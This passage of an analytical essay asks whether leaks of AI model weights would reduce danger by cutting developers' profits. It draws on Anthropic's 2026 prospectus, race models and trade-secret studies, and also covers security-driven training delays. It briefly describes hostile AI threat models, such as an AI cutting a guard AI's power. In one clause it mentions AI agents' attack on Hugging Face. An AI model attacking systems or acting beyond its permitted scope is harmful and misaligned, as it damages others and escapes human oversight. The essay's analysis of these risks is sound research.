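This is a strong objection to strategy-stealing, because careful people can't keep their share of power by copying strategies they refuse to use. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that guards a house. The guard can't simply wait for an attack, because a hostile AI might cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To be safe, the guard would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world outside the house.

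*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) looks at what the law would allow other AI systems to do against a dangerous one. A security company's AI could defend its clients' systems but could do little beyond them. A police AI could act only within its own country and only after somebody had broken the law. An army's AI could act abroad but might start a war. Governments could loosen these rules, at some risk to their own citizens.

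Barten and Martin note that a lawful AI would have advantages too, such as public trust, money and the cooperation of the authorities. But these may not help enough if an attacker can win outright through a single weak point, such as by gaining control of a weapon of mass destruction. Seth Herd, who replied to them, expects defensive measures of this kind to add months or years of safety, but to fail against AI that can plan at a truly superhuman level.

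Byrnes's objection would be weaker if people became willing to accept harsher measures. During pandemics, governments have closed borders and confined people to their homes, which would have seemed unthinkable a few months earlier. But they acted after the harm had started, and a defence against irreversible harm has to be in place beforehand.

A leak would make such a defence much more intrusive. If only one company has a dangerous model, inspectors need access to that company's data centres. If a foreign government has secretly stolen it, inspectors need access to data centres in a country that denies having the model. If the weights are public, they have to watch every place in the world with enough chips to run it.

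## How leaks affect the profits of AI companies

The commenter who made the sampling argument also suggested that leaks might do some good by cutting AI companies' profits. A leak costs a company money if customers switch to someone else running the stolen model, or if the company has to lower its prices to keep them. The loss depends on who could sell the model, what they would charge, which customers would buy it, and how soon a better model would replace it.

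Anthropic published the most useful figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 to disclose its finances and risks, as it had to do before selling shares to the public.

### Who could sell a stolen model

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Much of the rest went on research, training and sales, which someone with stolen weights could mostly skip. A seller who ran the model as cheaply as Anthropic does could charge a fifth of Anthropic's price and still make a profit.

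A thief selling access to Claude would probably have higher costs than Anthropic, because Anthropic has spent years writing software to run Claude efficiently on four families of chips. But even at three times Anthropic's cost, the thief would spend only 44 cents for every dollar that Anthropic charges.

Chips would be harder for the seller of a leaked model to find. Anthropic says it consistently has more demand than computing power. To take a tenth of Anthropic's business in the first half of 2026, an equally efficient seller would have needed about $240 million of computing. The shortage also reduces Anthropic's losses, since it can sell the capacity freed by departing customers to others who want it.

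The seller would also risk legal action. In the United States, the owner of a trade secret can sue a company that knowingly uses a stolen one, and some thefts are crimes. Publication may weaken this protection, because a file that anyone can download may no longer count as a secret, and whether copyright covers weights is unsettled. Still, a large cloud company would have little reason to risk a lawsuit by selling a model stolen from one of its biggest customers. The likely sellers are small, anonymous or based in countries that would not enforce an American judgment.

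Most of Anthropic's customers would be wary of buying access to a stolen model. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that nearly 12,000 customers spend more than $100,000 a year each and brought in 74% of revenue in the first half. A bank or a drug company is unlikely to send its confidential documents to an illegal service to save money. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would not list a stolen model. If an illegal seller attracted none of the large customers and half of the remaining business, Anthropic would lose about 13% of its revenue.

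Anthropic estimates that customers who violated its policies brought in 5–7% of its revenue from January to September, about $2 billion. In *Anthropic's S-1*, OnlyCFO (2026) interprets this as mainly other companies distilling Claude. These customers were already willing to break the rules, so they would presumably have wanted leaked weights. But Anthropic cut them off in August, so a leak can no longer reduce its revenue from them.

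Anthropic could respond to an illegal seller by cutting its prices, but this might cost it more than losing customers would. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. If it cut prices by 20% and customers used Claude as much as before, it would keep about 46 cents for the same usage, or 30% less. If it left prices unchanged and lost 13% of its business, it would keep roughly 13% less. A general price cut therefore makes sense only if the leak threatens a large part of the business.

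### Thefts that stay secret

A state that steals a model for espionage or weapons research has no reason to sell access to it openly, because doing so would reveal the theft. The developer would then lose only what that state would otherwise have paid for access, which is nothing if the developer refuses to sell to it.

The LessWrong commenter's doubt that a sophisticated hacker would publish stolen weights therefore weakens the claim about profits. But once open-weight models are as good as the stolen one, a state gains little by keeping its copy secret and might publish it to hurt American companies. By then, customers can already get the same abilities legally, so the leak would do little damage to profits.

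A competitor would also keep quiet about the theft, but it could distill the stolen model to improve its own, then sell the result to the developer's customers. The developer would lose money because a better competing model arrived sooner. If the theft shortened a model's profitable life from six months to five, the developer would lose a sixth of its profit from that model, even though nobody had sold a copy. A rival with a nearly equal model would gain much less from the theft, and a large American company would have a lot to lose in court.

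A competitor might prefer to steal the training methods. TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”* reports that in March 2025 Dario Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. Anthropic calls some of its improvements "compute multipliers". In the investor presentation that Willison transcribed, the company explains that a fourfold multiplier lets it train a model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. The gains from separate multipliers also compound. Weights lose their value when a better model appears, but such a method might remain useful for several generations of models.

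### A formula for lost profit

We can combine the chance of a leak with the damage it does. Suppose a model earns a steady profit until a better one replaces it, which takes M months on average. Leaks happen at random, after K months on average. If a leak happens before the model is replaced, it removes a fraction d of the profit from then on.

The model is replaced at a rate of 1/M a month and leaks at a rate of 1/K, so the chance that the leak comes first is:

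(1/K) / (1/M + 1/K) = M/(M + K)

Because the rates are constant, a model that has just leaked would still have had M more months of profit ahead of it on average, the same as a new model. The leak removes a fraction d of that. Since the model's total expected profit without leaks is also M months' worth, the expected share of profit lost is:

Share lost = d × M/(M + K)

The table uses an average of 24 months until a leak. All the inputs are illustrative, including this one.

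| Average time until a better model replaces it | Leak ends all profit | Leak removes 30% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 3% |
| 6 months | 20% | 6% |
| 12 months | 33% | 10% |
| 24 months | 50% | 15% |

A company whose models quickly become obsolete has less to lose from a leak, because most of its models will be replaced before anybody steals them. The 24-month row more closely represents the theft of a training method.

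The result also depends on which kinds of leak are likely. Suppose three-quarters of leaks are secret thefts that cost the company 2% of its remaining profit, and a quarter are public leaks that cost it 30%. The average leak then costs 9% of remaining profit. With a six-month model life and a leak every two years on average, the expected loss is 1.8%. If leaks happen every ten years on average, it falls to about 0.4%.

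Assuming that models are replaced at a constant rate may overstate how much leaks reduce profit. It implies that a few models stay profitable for a very long time, and those are the most likely to leak before they are replaced. If every model lasted exactly six months, a leak that ended all profit would reduce expected profit by about 12%, compared with 20% in the table.

Growing profits have the opposite effect, because a leak then removes the profit from the most valuable months. If a model's profit grew by 5% a month, the 20% would rise to about 26%. According to Sacra (2026), Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. But much of that growth came from new models, so we can't infer from these figures how fast the profit from any single model grows.

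The formula also leaves out any profit lost on the developer's next model. Some customers might keep using a cheap stolen copy after the developer has released something better. If the leak also cut the next model's profit by 10%, the loss in the main example would rise from 6% to 8%.

### Testing the formula on Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus gives a clue about how long models remain profitable. As OnlyCFO notes, models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. Suppose Anthropic releases models at an even pace and each earns the same steady amount until it is replaced. An 80% share would then mean that models last about 2.7 months on average if their chance of being replaced stays the same as they age, or 5.6 months if they all last equally long.

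Either way, with an average of 24 months until a leak, the expected loss is about 10–11% if a leak ends all profit and about 3% if it removes 30% of it. This is a rough estimate, since companies release models irregularly and some models are far more popular than others. But the share was *over* 80%, which suggests even shorter model lives and smaller losses.

These percentages apply to what Anthropic earns by selling access to a model. The company spends slightly more than that on research and other costs. Its operating loss in the first half was $693 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The loss would have nearly doubled to about $1.3 billion if it had earned 6% less from selling access, and would have reached about $2.8 billion if it had earned 20% less. A fairly small loss of business can therefore greatly affect the profit of a company that is close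 to breaking even.

Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not it needs it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the third-quarter pace, its revenue would be $67.8 billion a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* warns that customers mostly pay according to use, while many of these costs are fixed.

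The total overstates what Anthropic is certain to owe. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, counted up to $807 billion in the original filing but note that some contracts can be cancelled. For example, Anthropic can leave a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. That deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). But Anthropic cannot cancel most of its cloud computing agreements, under which it owes around $450 billion over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi.

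Even so, Anthropic could probably afford a bad leak. If one model brought in all of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and a leak cut that model's gross profit by 30% for six months, the company would lose about $6.7 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised another $107.3 billion by selling shares in November. A single leak would hurt its results for a few quarters but would not threaten its survival, unless the leak also made lenders and investors lose confidence.

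Anthropic tells investors that theft is a risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings about hackers working for states, spies who might get jobs at the company under false identities, and outsiders who might pressure employees to share secrets. Anthropic also warns that advanced models may become so similar that they compete mainly on price. A prospectus has to cover almost anything that could go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a theft is. Investors could read them and still valued the company at about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

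Protecting a model can cost more than the expected loss from a leak. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, some of which may not have been about theft. If rivals will overtake a model six months after its planned release, a one-month delay costs about 17% of its profit, nearly three times the 6% expected loss from leaks in the main example. Most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people, so a company that thought only about profit might spend too little on security.

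### Competition from open-weight models

No frontier company's best model has leaked publicly, but these companies all compete with open-weight models that anyone can download and sell. That competition is the closest thing to a test of how a leak would affect prices and sales.

AI prices have fallen. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July. It also cites figures from the research company Morningstar that show the price of processing text with AI falling from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Moonshot sells access to its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

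Customers have also moved towards open-weight models, but mostly for cheaper work. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Yet nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there still went to Anthropic. Since Anthropic handled less than half of the traffic, its customers must have paid, on average, at least about twice as much as users of open models for the same amount of text.

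One reason is that a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July prices ranging from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. But PitchBook argues that the price per token has little to do with the cost of a task, which depends more on how many steps a model takes and how often it fails. Suppose one model costs $5 per million tokens, uses four million tokens on a task and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $40. Another model that costs $25 per million tokens, uses one million and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $28 per success.

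Anthropic kept a larger share of each sale even as its prices fell. After the cost of serving customers, it kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. It told investors that its September price cuts did not reduce its margins, because the new models cost less to run.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, compared with 144% in the quarter before, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Open-weight models may be part of the explanation, but other factors could have slowed its growth even without them. Hindustan Times reports that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft had been pushing their staff to use in-house tools, and that daily use of OpenAI's coding product Codex had risen tenfold since early August. Thezvi adds that people disliked several of Anthropic's models at the time.

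Financial markets have also overreacted to open-weight competition before. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American reasoning models and had apparently cost much less to develop. On 27 January, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion, about 17% of its market value, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025. Nvidia sells chips rather than models, but the episode is still a reason not to treat a fall in share prices as a measure of lost profit.

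Competition from open-weight models is an imperfect guide to the effect of leaks, because some differences make leaks less harmful to profits and others make them more harmful. Large companies can legally run an open-weight model on their own computers or buy it from a reputable supplier, and they can expect its developer to release a better version in a few months. Buyers of a stolen model get none of these benefits, so a leak should take fewer customers from AI companies than an open-weight model of the same quality would.

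But open-weight models are usually some months behind, whereas a leaked model is exactly as good as the one the developer is selling. Customers who pay Anthropic extra because Claude makes fewer mistakes would lose no quality by switching to a stolen Claude. The evidence from Vercel shows that people will pay more for a better model, but not how much they would pay to get the same model from its lawful owner.

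### The rest of the moat

An AI company's advantage over competitors depends on more than its model weights. The company also sells a service that a thief cannot easily copy, so exclusive control of the weights hardly matters for keeping customers who would never consider a stolen model.

Computing capacity is probably the advantage that best protects an AI company's profits after a leak. Stealing a model doesn't give the thief any data centres, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reserved a large share of the chips that manufacturers will make over the next few years. A seller who can't get chips can't serve many customers, however cheap or good the stolen model is. This protects a company less if its rivals also have plenty of chips, which is true of Google but much less true of the Chinese developers.

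Products also keep customers loyal. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis from before the prospectus, argued that Anthropic's moat was its programming tool, Claude Code, which had 54% of the business market for coding tools. Companies had built it into how they test and approve software, so replacing it would take far more work than choosing another model. PitchBook expected leads on benchmarks to fade within 6–12 months but the difficulty of switching to last. The rapid growth of Codex soon afterwards suggests that switching was easier than PitchBook thought, at least for some customers.

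Customers' other ties to Anthropic vary in strength. Those who were paying a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as spending nothing. But five customers bring in about a quarter of revenue, and many customers have no long-term contract. The marketplaces help Anthropic reach large businesses that already buy from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although all three also sell their own models. A stolen model would be least attractive to customers who buy this way, since they value the convenience of a single supplier and a contract their lawyers have approved.

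The formula captures speed of improvement best. If a company replaces its models every few months, a thief has to steal each new one to keep up, and customers who want the latest model have to stay with the company. Anthropic's plans depend on maintaining that speed. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems build their own successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

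This plan could make the competitive advantage easier to steal. Anthropic told investors that moving Claude to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but that its model Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. A thief who had Mythos could ask it to do the same for their own chips.

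## Whether lower profits would slow AI development or speed up the race

For leaks to reduce danger by cutting profits, every step in this table has to hold:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A leak weakens the developer's moat | Customers, or the rivals who serve them, can use the stolen weights |
| Investors expect lower returns | They think future models will leak too, and early enough to matter |
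| They invest less | They were investing for profit, and nobody else takes their place |
| The best models improve more slowly | Money limits progress more than ideas or the supply of chips |
| People use the extra time to make AI safer | Developers keep paying for safety work when they have less money |

The effect can shrink at each step, and the last step could reverse it, because a company that needs to save money might cut safety research first.

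The LessWrong commenter who made the sampling argument only sketched this reasoning. *Hot Take*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), develops it with two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no commercial or military advantage, and only a philanthropist would pay to build AI as capable as a human at almost everything. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build such a system could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. The real world is somewhere in between, and the post suggests that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive.

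Others apply the same reasoning to rival states. If the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less harmful. Better security therefore makes winning more valuable and losing worse.

*Hot Take* points out that the theory predicts hardly anyone would invest in building today's models, since several governments could probably steal them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Theft probably costs a developer much less than the theory assumes. Even after warning investors about theft, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The threat of leaks doesn't seem to be keeping much money out of AI.

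### Evidence from trade secret law

Nobody has measured how thefts affect investment in AI, but economists have studied what happened when American states changed their legal protection of trade secrets. From the early 1980s, states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times, and its effect on existing protection varied by state. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) used these differences to study companies' research spending between 1979 and 1998. For the average company, the Act was associated with 3.2% more research spending in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% more in computers and office equipment. Research spending did not change significantly in industrial machinery or in soaps and cleaners.

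Studies of another legal change disagree about whether stronger protection helps innovation. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a court can stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to reveal secrets. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, compared inventors in states that adopted the doctrine with unaffected inventors elsewhere and found that it reduced innovation, as measured by patents. In an earlier version of the paper, Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu (2017) found results that fit the explanation that inventors had less reason to impress other employers, but did not support the idea that inventors who moved less also combined fewer ideas. However, *Intellectual property allocation and firm investments in innovation* finds that the same doctrine increased innovation and investment in high-technology industries,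 with no such effect in low-technology ones.

Patents are a poor measure of research investment, because a company that can protect its secrets has less need to patent them. *Secrecy and Patents* associates the Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 38.6% fewer patents, although Png found that research spending rose in some industries. Png's result is the better guide, and it suggests that weaker protection might reduce research spending in an industry like AI by a few per cent.

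Weaker protection also helps other companies learn. Wang (2023) finds that companies gained 27–51% less from a similar company's research if that company was in a state that had adopted the Act. If this applies to AI, leaks could slightly reduce the leading developer's spending but help its rivals much more.

These studies are only a rough guide. They compare stronger laws with weaker ones and don't test whether companies that suffered thefts fared differently from others. The laws mostly affect departing employees and domestic competitors, whereas a foreign intelligence agency can ignore an American court. AI companies also invest far more relative to their revenue than most of the companies in the studies, so losing investors' confidence could hurt them more.

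Still, we can estimate how much time a modest fall in investment would buy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If the same relationship holds for the whole industry, a permanent cut in everyone's computing power would delay progress by roughly this much:

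| Cut in computing power | Delay |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4 days |
| 10% | 2 weeks |
| 30% | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 3 months |

Leaks would have to reduce computing power by more than 90% to delay AI development by a year. This calculation ignores any loss of researchers and assumes past trends continue, but a 3% cut would matter much only if the calculation were wrong by a very large factor.

### How thefts could make developers hurry

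If a rival steals a developer's best model, the developer's lead shrinks, leaving it less time for safety work. The rival also has less reason to be careful, because it now sees a chance of winning. Governments may also fund the race because they want power, whether or not AI development is profitable.

Someone in a LessWrong debate gave an example in which a leading country has an AI system that can do most AI research, and enough chips to reach superintelligence in eight months. Its rival has a fifth of the chips and would need 40 months even with the same model. But neither side knows these figures, and the leader fears that a rival that stole the model might need only five months. If the model were secure, the rival would first need at least 12 months to build its own equivalent, so the leader could count on 17 months. It could then spend more than half of its computing power on safety,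 negotiate with the rival and still expect to finish first.

The theft causes a rush in this example even though the rival is actually far behind. The leader reacts to the worst case it considers plausible, and a theft makes that case much worse.

Another participant replied that secrecy can also make a race worse. If two equally advanced countries each think there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead, both may speed up, and each may then speed up again in response to the other. If they could steal each other's models, they would discover that they were level. Countries benefit in a similar way from being able to count each other's nuclear weapons. But a stolen model that does AI research would also help the thief build its next model, which counting warheads doesn't do for a country's arsenal. Letting rivals test a model without taking its weights would avoid this problem, and would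 still show them where they stood if they could be sure they were testing the strongest model.

A third person thought that what mattered most was when developers would become secure. A company might build a powerful model for commercial reasons despite the risk of theft, and a foreign government might steal it. The company's own government would then secure the company and race to stay ahead of the thief. This scenario seems more plausible than the hopeful one, given how little the risk of theft has discouraged investors so far.

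*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people played a simplified race, those who were behind had stronger incentives to take risks, while those who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development. Once one competitor acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so, which suggests that one careless holder of a model can make others careless. A theft helps the side that is behind and hurts the one that is ahead, so its net effect on safety is hard to predict from this experiment.

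### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to create the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

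A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When μ is high, differences in capability matter a lot compared with what a team can gain by taking risks.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing only its own level of safety. The probability of disaster then depends on what the teams know:

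- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, it is 1 − μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).
- If everyone knows every team's capability, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

These formulas apply when μ is fairly small. Once μ is large enough that some teams choose complete safety, other formulas apply, and the table uses those where needed.

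| Teams | Enmity, e | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, and giving capability more weight (a higher μ) lowers it. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

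Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When all capabilities are known, the leader chooses its safety according to how close the second team is:

Leader's safety = Δ/e

Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and safety can't exceed 1. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.5, it has a 50% chance of success. A theft that halves the gap lowers that chance to 25%. If the gap closes completely, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain. Stolen weights would rarely close the whole gap, because capability also depends on chips and staff.

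In the model, the EA Forum argument implies lower enmity, e, because a team that expects to steal the winner's AI afterwards has less to fear from losing. The leader's safety is its lead, Δ, divided by e, so **the threat of theft makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.** For example, if the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the chance of success drops from 50% to 33%.

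The effect of theft on safety therefore depends on when it happens. The prospect of stealing the finished system improves safety because it reduces enmity without shortening the lead, whereas a theft during the race shortens the lead immediately. But someone who could steal the finished system could probably steal an earlier one too. Losing would also still be very bad if the winner could use its AI to prevent theft.

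A public leak could add teams as well. In the first two rows of the table, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% when no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities. But a new holder of the model counts as a team only if it has enough chips and expertise to compete to build the next system.

A leader that doesn't know about a theft has no reason to cut its safety. In the earlier example, where the leader is ahead by 0.5 and e is 1, a rival that secretly becomes just as capable and knows the leader's plans can win by choosing slightly less than 50% safety. The risk therefore stays at about 50% instead of rising to 100%. In this model, a theft does the most damage when the victim finds out and reacts, but a real developer that knows about a theft could also warn others and improve its defences.

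### A model in which sharing everything slows everyone

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams and leave out the pace of development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how quickly competing companies choose to develop AI. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time, but the company may lose the commercial prize for leading.

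A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. With three companies and Gan's other values, the threshold is 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. If one rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be 0.25%.

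| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Being early matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Being early doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81% |

The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the model to match them, so the comparisons are more informative than the probabilities.

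This model gives the best formal support for the idea that leaks help. If every company immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. A smaller prize also helps. By Gan's formula, halving the prize would lower the threshold from 8.3% to about 5.8%. The threshold for two racing companies is 5.0%, so the probability of catastrophe would fall to somewhere between 53% and 75%.

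But a typical leak is very different from everyone publishing immediately, because it gives somebody a finished AI model without the discoveries behind it, comes after a delay, and may reach only one rival. Gan notes that delays and private research would bring back some of the incentive to race, and leaves foreign rivals out of the economic model. In that model, the probability of catastrophe would rise to 81% if a leak helped a fourth company to compete. Computing power also grows at a fixed rate in the model regardless of profits, so we can't use it to predict whether investors would spend less.

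### Anthropic's delayed training run

The threat of theft slowed a leading developer in 2026, though not by reducing its profits. Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had postponed the first stage of training for a new frontier model to protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft (NDTV, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). The company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

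Amodei gave more details on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and begun moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

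Anthropic delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research, so the delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company's products still came out on schedule. The blog accepts that something did move, because a false statement in a prospectus would be legally risky.

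Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain part of the rise.

The risk of theft slows only developers who take it seriously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some companies have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitments on security. If the careful companies pause development to improve their defences while the others continue, the others gain an advantage. The slowdown also ends once the careful companies finish the security work.

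In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage says companies find it hard to adopt strong security because they are only a few months ahead of their closest competitors, and restricting access to models and information slows research. A company could not accept measures that halved its speed. He therefore wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better protection. He thinks they should concentrate on model weights, which are very large files that few employees need to handle directly. A secret method is much harder to protect, because an employee can remember it and explain it in a sentence or two.

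Shared security of this kind would remove some of the reason for delays like Anthropic's. It would also make it safer for a company to slow down for other reasons, because rivals would be less able to steal the model it was holding back.

### Slowing down on purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models. He worried that AI had started to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face also concerned him. He thinks even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

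Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also rejects a view similar to the sampling argument, that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. On this view, if lower profits slowed development but everyone stayed equally careless, most of the extra time would be wasted.

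Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the law Amodei proposes. A frontier company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait of its own.

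Lifland estimated the median effect of these waits, assuming that companies applied them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Even the 14-day wait is a longer delay than the few days that a 3% fall in investment might cause, and it doesn't put a dangerous model in anyone else's hands. Lifland still considers the proposals much too weak. He thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, and that this probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is far too short.

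ChinaTalk is more optimistic about slowing down without such an agreement. It puts China six or seven months behind the United States, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. A theft would undermine this by giving a Chinese company the model that an American one was holding back.

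A tax on AI profits could also reduce investment without spreading any weights, and a government could spend the money on safety. Alternatively, companies could adopt a windfall clause, a promise to share any exceptionally large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea with a version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Sharing the winner's profits makes losing the race less bad, which lowers enmity, and it doesn't help a rival catch up. A leak may also make losing less bad, but it usually helps rivals catch up.

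Some companies may avoid taxes and promises, which weakens both. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan expects it to do little to slow AI development. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they may develop AI.

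### If governments take over

The hope that leaks will slow AI development depends on its funders wanting a profit. A government that saw AI as a matter of national survival could pay for it through taxes or borrowing, whether or not anyone could sell the results. Stealing a model from such a project would shorten the government's lead but wouldn't remove its reason to fund the work.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competition between countries encourages closer state involvement in frontier AI, with tighter controls and fewer separate projects. The same competition makes countries too suspicious to verify each other's promises. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. A profit-seeking company can decide that a model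 is too expensive to build, but a government determined not to fall behind might keep paying.

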